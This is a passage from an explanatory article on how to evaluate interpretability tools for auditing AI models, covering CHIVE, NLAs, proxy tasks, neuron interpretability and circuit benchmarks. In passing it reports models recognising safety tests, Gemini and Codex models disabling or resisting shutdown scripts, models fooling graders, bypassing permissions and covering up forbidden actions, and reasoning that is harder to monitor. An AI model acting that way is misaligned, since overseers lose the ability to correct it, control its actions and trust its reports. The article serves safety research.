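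In another case, Gemma had to look up information about streamers on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor therefore put less weight on the default setting and wrongly concluded that changing it would make no difference.

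The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of these edits and 30% of the edits that left the behaviour unchanged. But most of this information was already visible in the conversation, and adding the hints to the predictor's own estimate raised ROC-AUC by only 0.001.

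The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the 682 edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on the 612 that didn't. Overall accuracy fell from about 73% to 72%.

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In one such game, the target model had to keep a word secret. A successful strategy was to look for concepts that were active just before the model's reply but that the conversation hadn't mentioned. Natural mistakes tend to come from something in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, so no active concept looks out of place.

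If that is right, a tool could improve on planted behaviours by getting better at spotting out-of-place concepts, without becoming more useful on natural behaviours. A higher score on AuditBench therefore doesn't establish progress on natural flaws. Black-box tools also outperform the original white-box ones on that benchmark.

### Reasons to keep using the tools in real audits

Anthropic uses tools like these to examine its models before release. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools may still be useful for this. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Auditors are often interested in more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and the activations may represent that more clearly. Auditors can also focus on unusually specific or surprising output,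 whereas the test averages over ordinary cases.

They also point out that auditors often want to know what a model represented rather than what would have changed its behaviour. For example, an auditor may find signs that a model recognised its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. That can be worth knowing even if it doesn't reveal what caused the behaviour.

These are reasonable points, but the first is speculative, and the researchers concede that failure on simple behaviours is not encouraging for harder ones. Claims about what a model believed also often imply causal claims. For example, learning that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" and testing them with experiments where possible. A comparison with someone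 who only read the transcript would be easy to include, but they note that most of the published case studies lack one, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

Another defence is that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four examples from the NLA paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models, which had no tools and couldn't have read the NLA paper. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the right explanation in at least 60% of attempts.

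There were only four examples, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that auditors find it easier to think of explanations than to choose between them. The researchers agree that the tools can be a source of useful ideas in other work, such as searching many transcripts for oddities.

### The case for measurable tasks

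CHIVE is useful only as a proxy, because anyone who wants to know the effect of an edit can simply try it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should measure progress on tasks like this, which it calls proxy tasks. Each should stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make you believe you were closer to the goal.

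Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's safety tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better despite years of research on them, which reconstruction scores would not have shown.

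The DeepMind team is aware that people can become too attached to a proxy, and it recommends several safeguards:

- Ask regularly how someone could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal, and test the method on different data.
- Change or drop the task if it stops tracking the goal.
- Try simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.
- Check for side effects. The direction subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, for instance, might have caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it, although the team doubts this.
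- Confirm an explanation by predicting what the model will do, not by showing that an SAE feature has a convincing label.

The team followed its own advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because an instruction to finish some maths problems conflicted with the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they never needed a white-box tool. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

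*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's post, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. This is a particular problem for reruns, because the team would change a task that no longer tracks its goal, but a rerun needs the task to stay the same. The best compromise is probably to keep the old task and link it to a new one, as with any changed test.

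Researchers can also get a good result on a task without understanding the model well. The team says that the researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside it. The team suggests testing understanding by making predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the model refusing. Members of the team had tested this prediction and found that it was correct.

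### Progress that old scores could miss

Some critics think the emphasis on tasks is itself a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field that tries to pursue both understanding and better scores ends up putting the scores first. It considers NLAs a failure by both standards, because people can't trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues more broadly that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by working backwards from an application.

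The DeepMind team replies that this may be true and that part of the field should work this way, but it thinks too many researchers already do because they find such work the most appealing. The team's members disagree about the right balance.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay shows how understanding might improve without any change in an old score. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that early researchers studied most, were easy to interpret. With later improvements in network design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, InceptionV1 was unusually hard to interpret, and scores on it could stay low while researchers became able to interpret most modern networks.

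Two studies from November 2026 also found that neurons are easier to understand than many researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only at what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. This isn't fully independent evidence for the essay, because Cammarata co-wrote the study.

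Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

The idea that old benchmarks miss real progress is also hard to refute, because its supporters can count higher scores as progress and blame the test when scores don't rise. For about six years, people thought they understood the car detector, but Cammarata now thinks they misread it, so a researcher's sense of having understood something isn't enough to show progress.

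The solution is to say in advance what the new understanding should make possible. Tigges and colleagues do this when they test whether their descriptions predict a neuron's activity. A harder test would be to give CHIVE's predictor descriptions of the relevant neurons and see whether it predicts better than it does from the conversation alone. An improvement would be strong evidence for Cammarata's view. If there were none, that would count against his view, at least for behaviour of that kind, but it wouldn't prove that the neurons are unreadable.

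### Whether old circuit tests still matter

Circuit tests give high scores to the kind of full explanation that Anthropic's interpretability team used to pursue. In the December 2026 priorities update, Lindsey reports that such explanations have proved difficult to produce, while turning activations into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools on deployed models.

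There are practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also investigated cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits what Karvonen and colleagues found.

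The name task involves explaining how GPT-2 small chooses one word, whereas an investigator may need to know why a large model took a particular action after hours of using tools. The DeepMind team doesn't include GPT-2 small among the settings it considers reliably useful, and it asks for a stronger justification from anyone who studies such small models. A better circuit for the name task is therefore weak evidence that a method would help in a real investigation.

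But circuits describe how one thing causes another, which is what the NLA's output lacked. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain this information, and that finding it may require access to the weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools fail to extract it. If the first explanation is right, circuit recovery could become more important, and InterpBench would remain an easy way to rule out methods that can't find even a small known circuit.

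CHIVE can't currently show whether circuits would help a predictor. Most circuit methods run the model on a changed prompt or alter its activations, but CHIVE only lets tools read the model's internals. A modified version could let a circuit method use other prompts, as long as they were unrelated to the proposed edit. Researchers could then compare a predictor given the resulting circuit with one given only the conversation.
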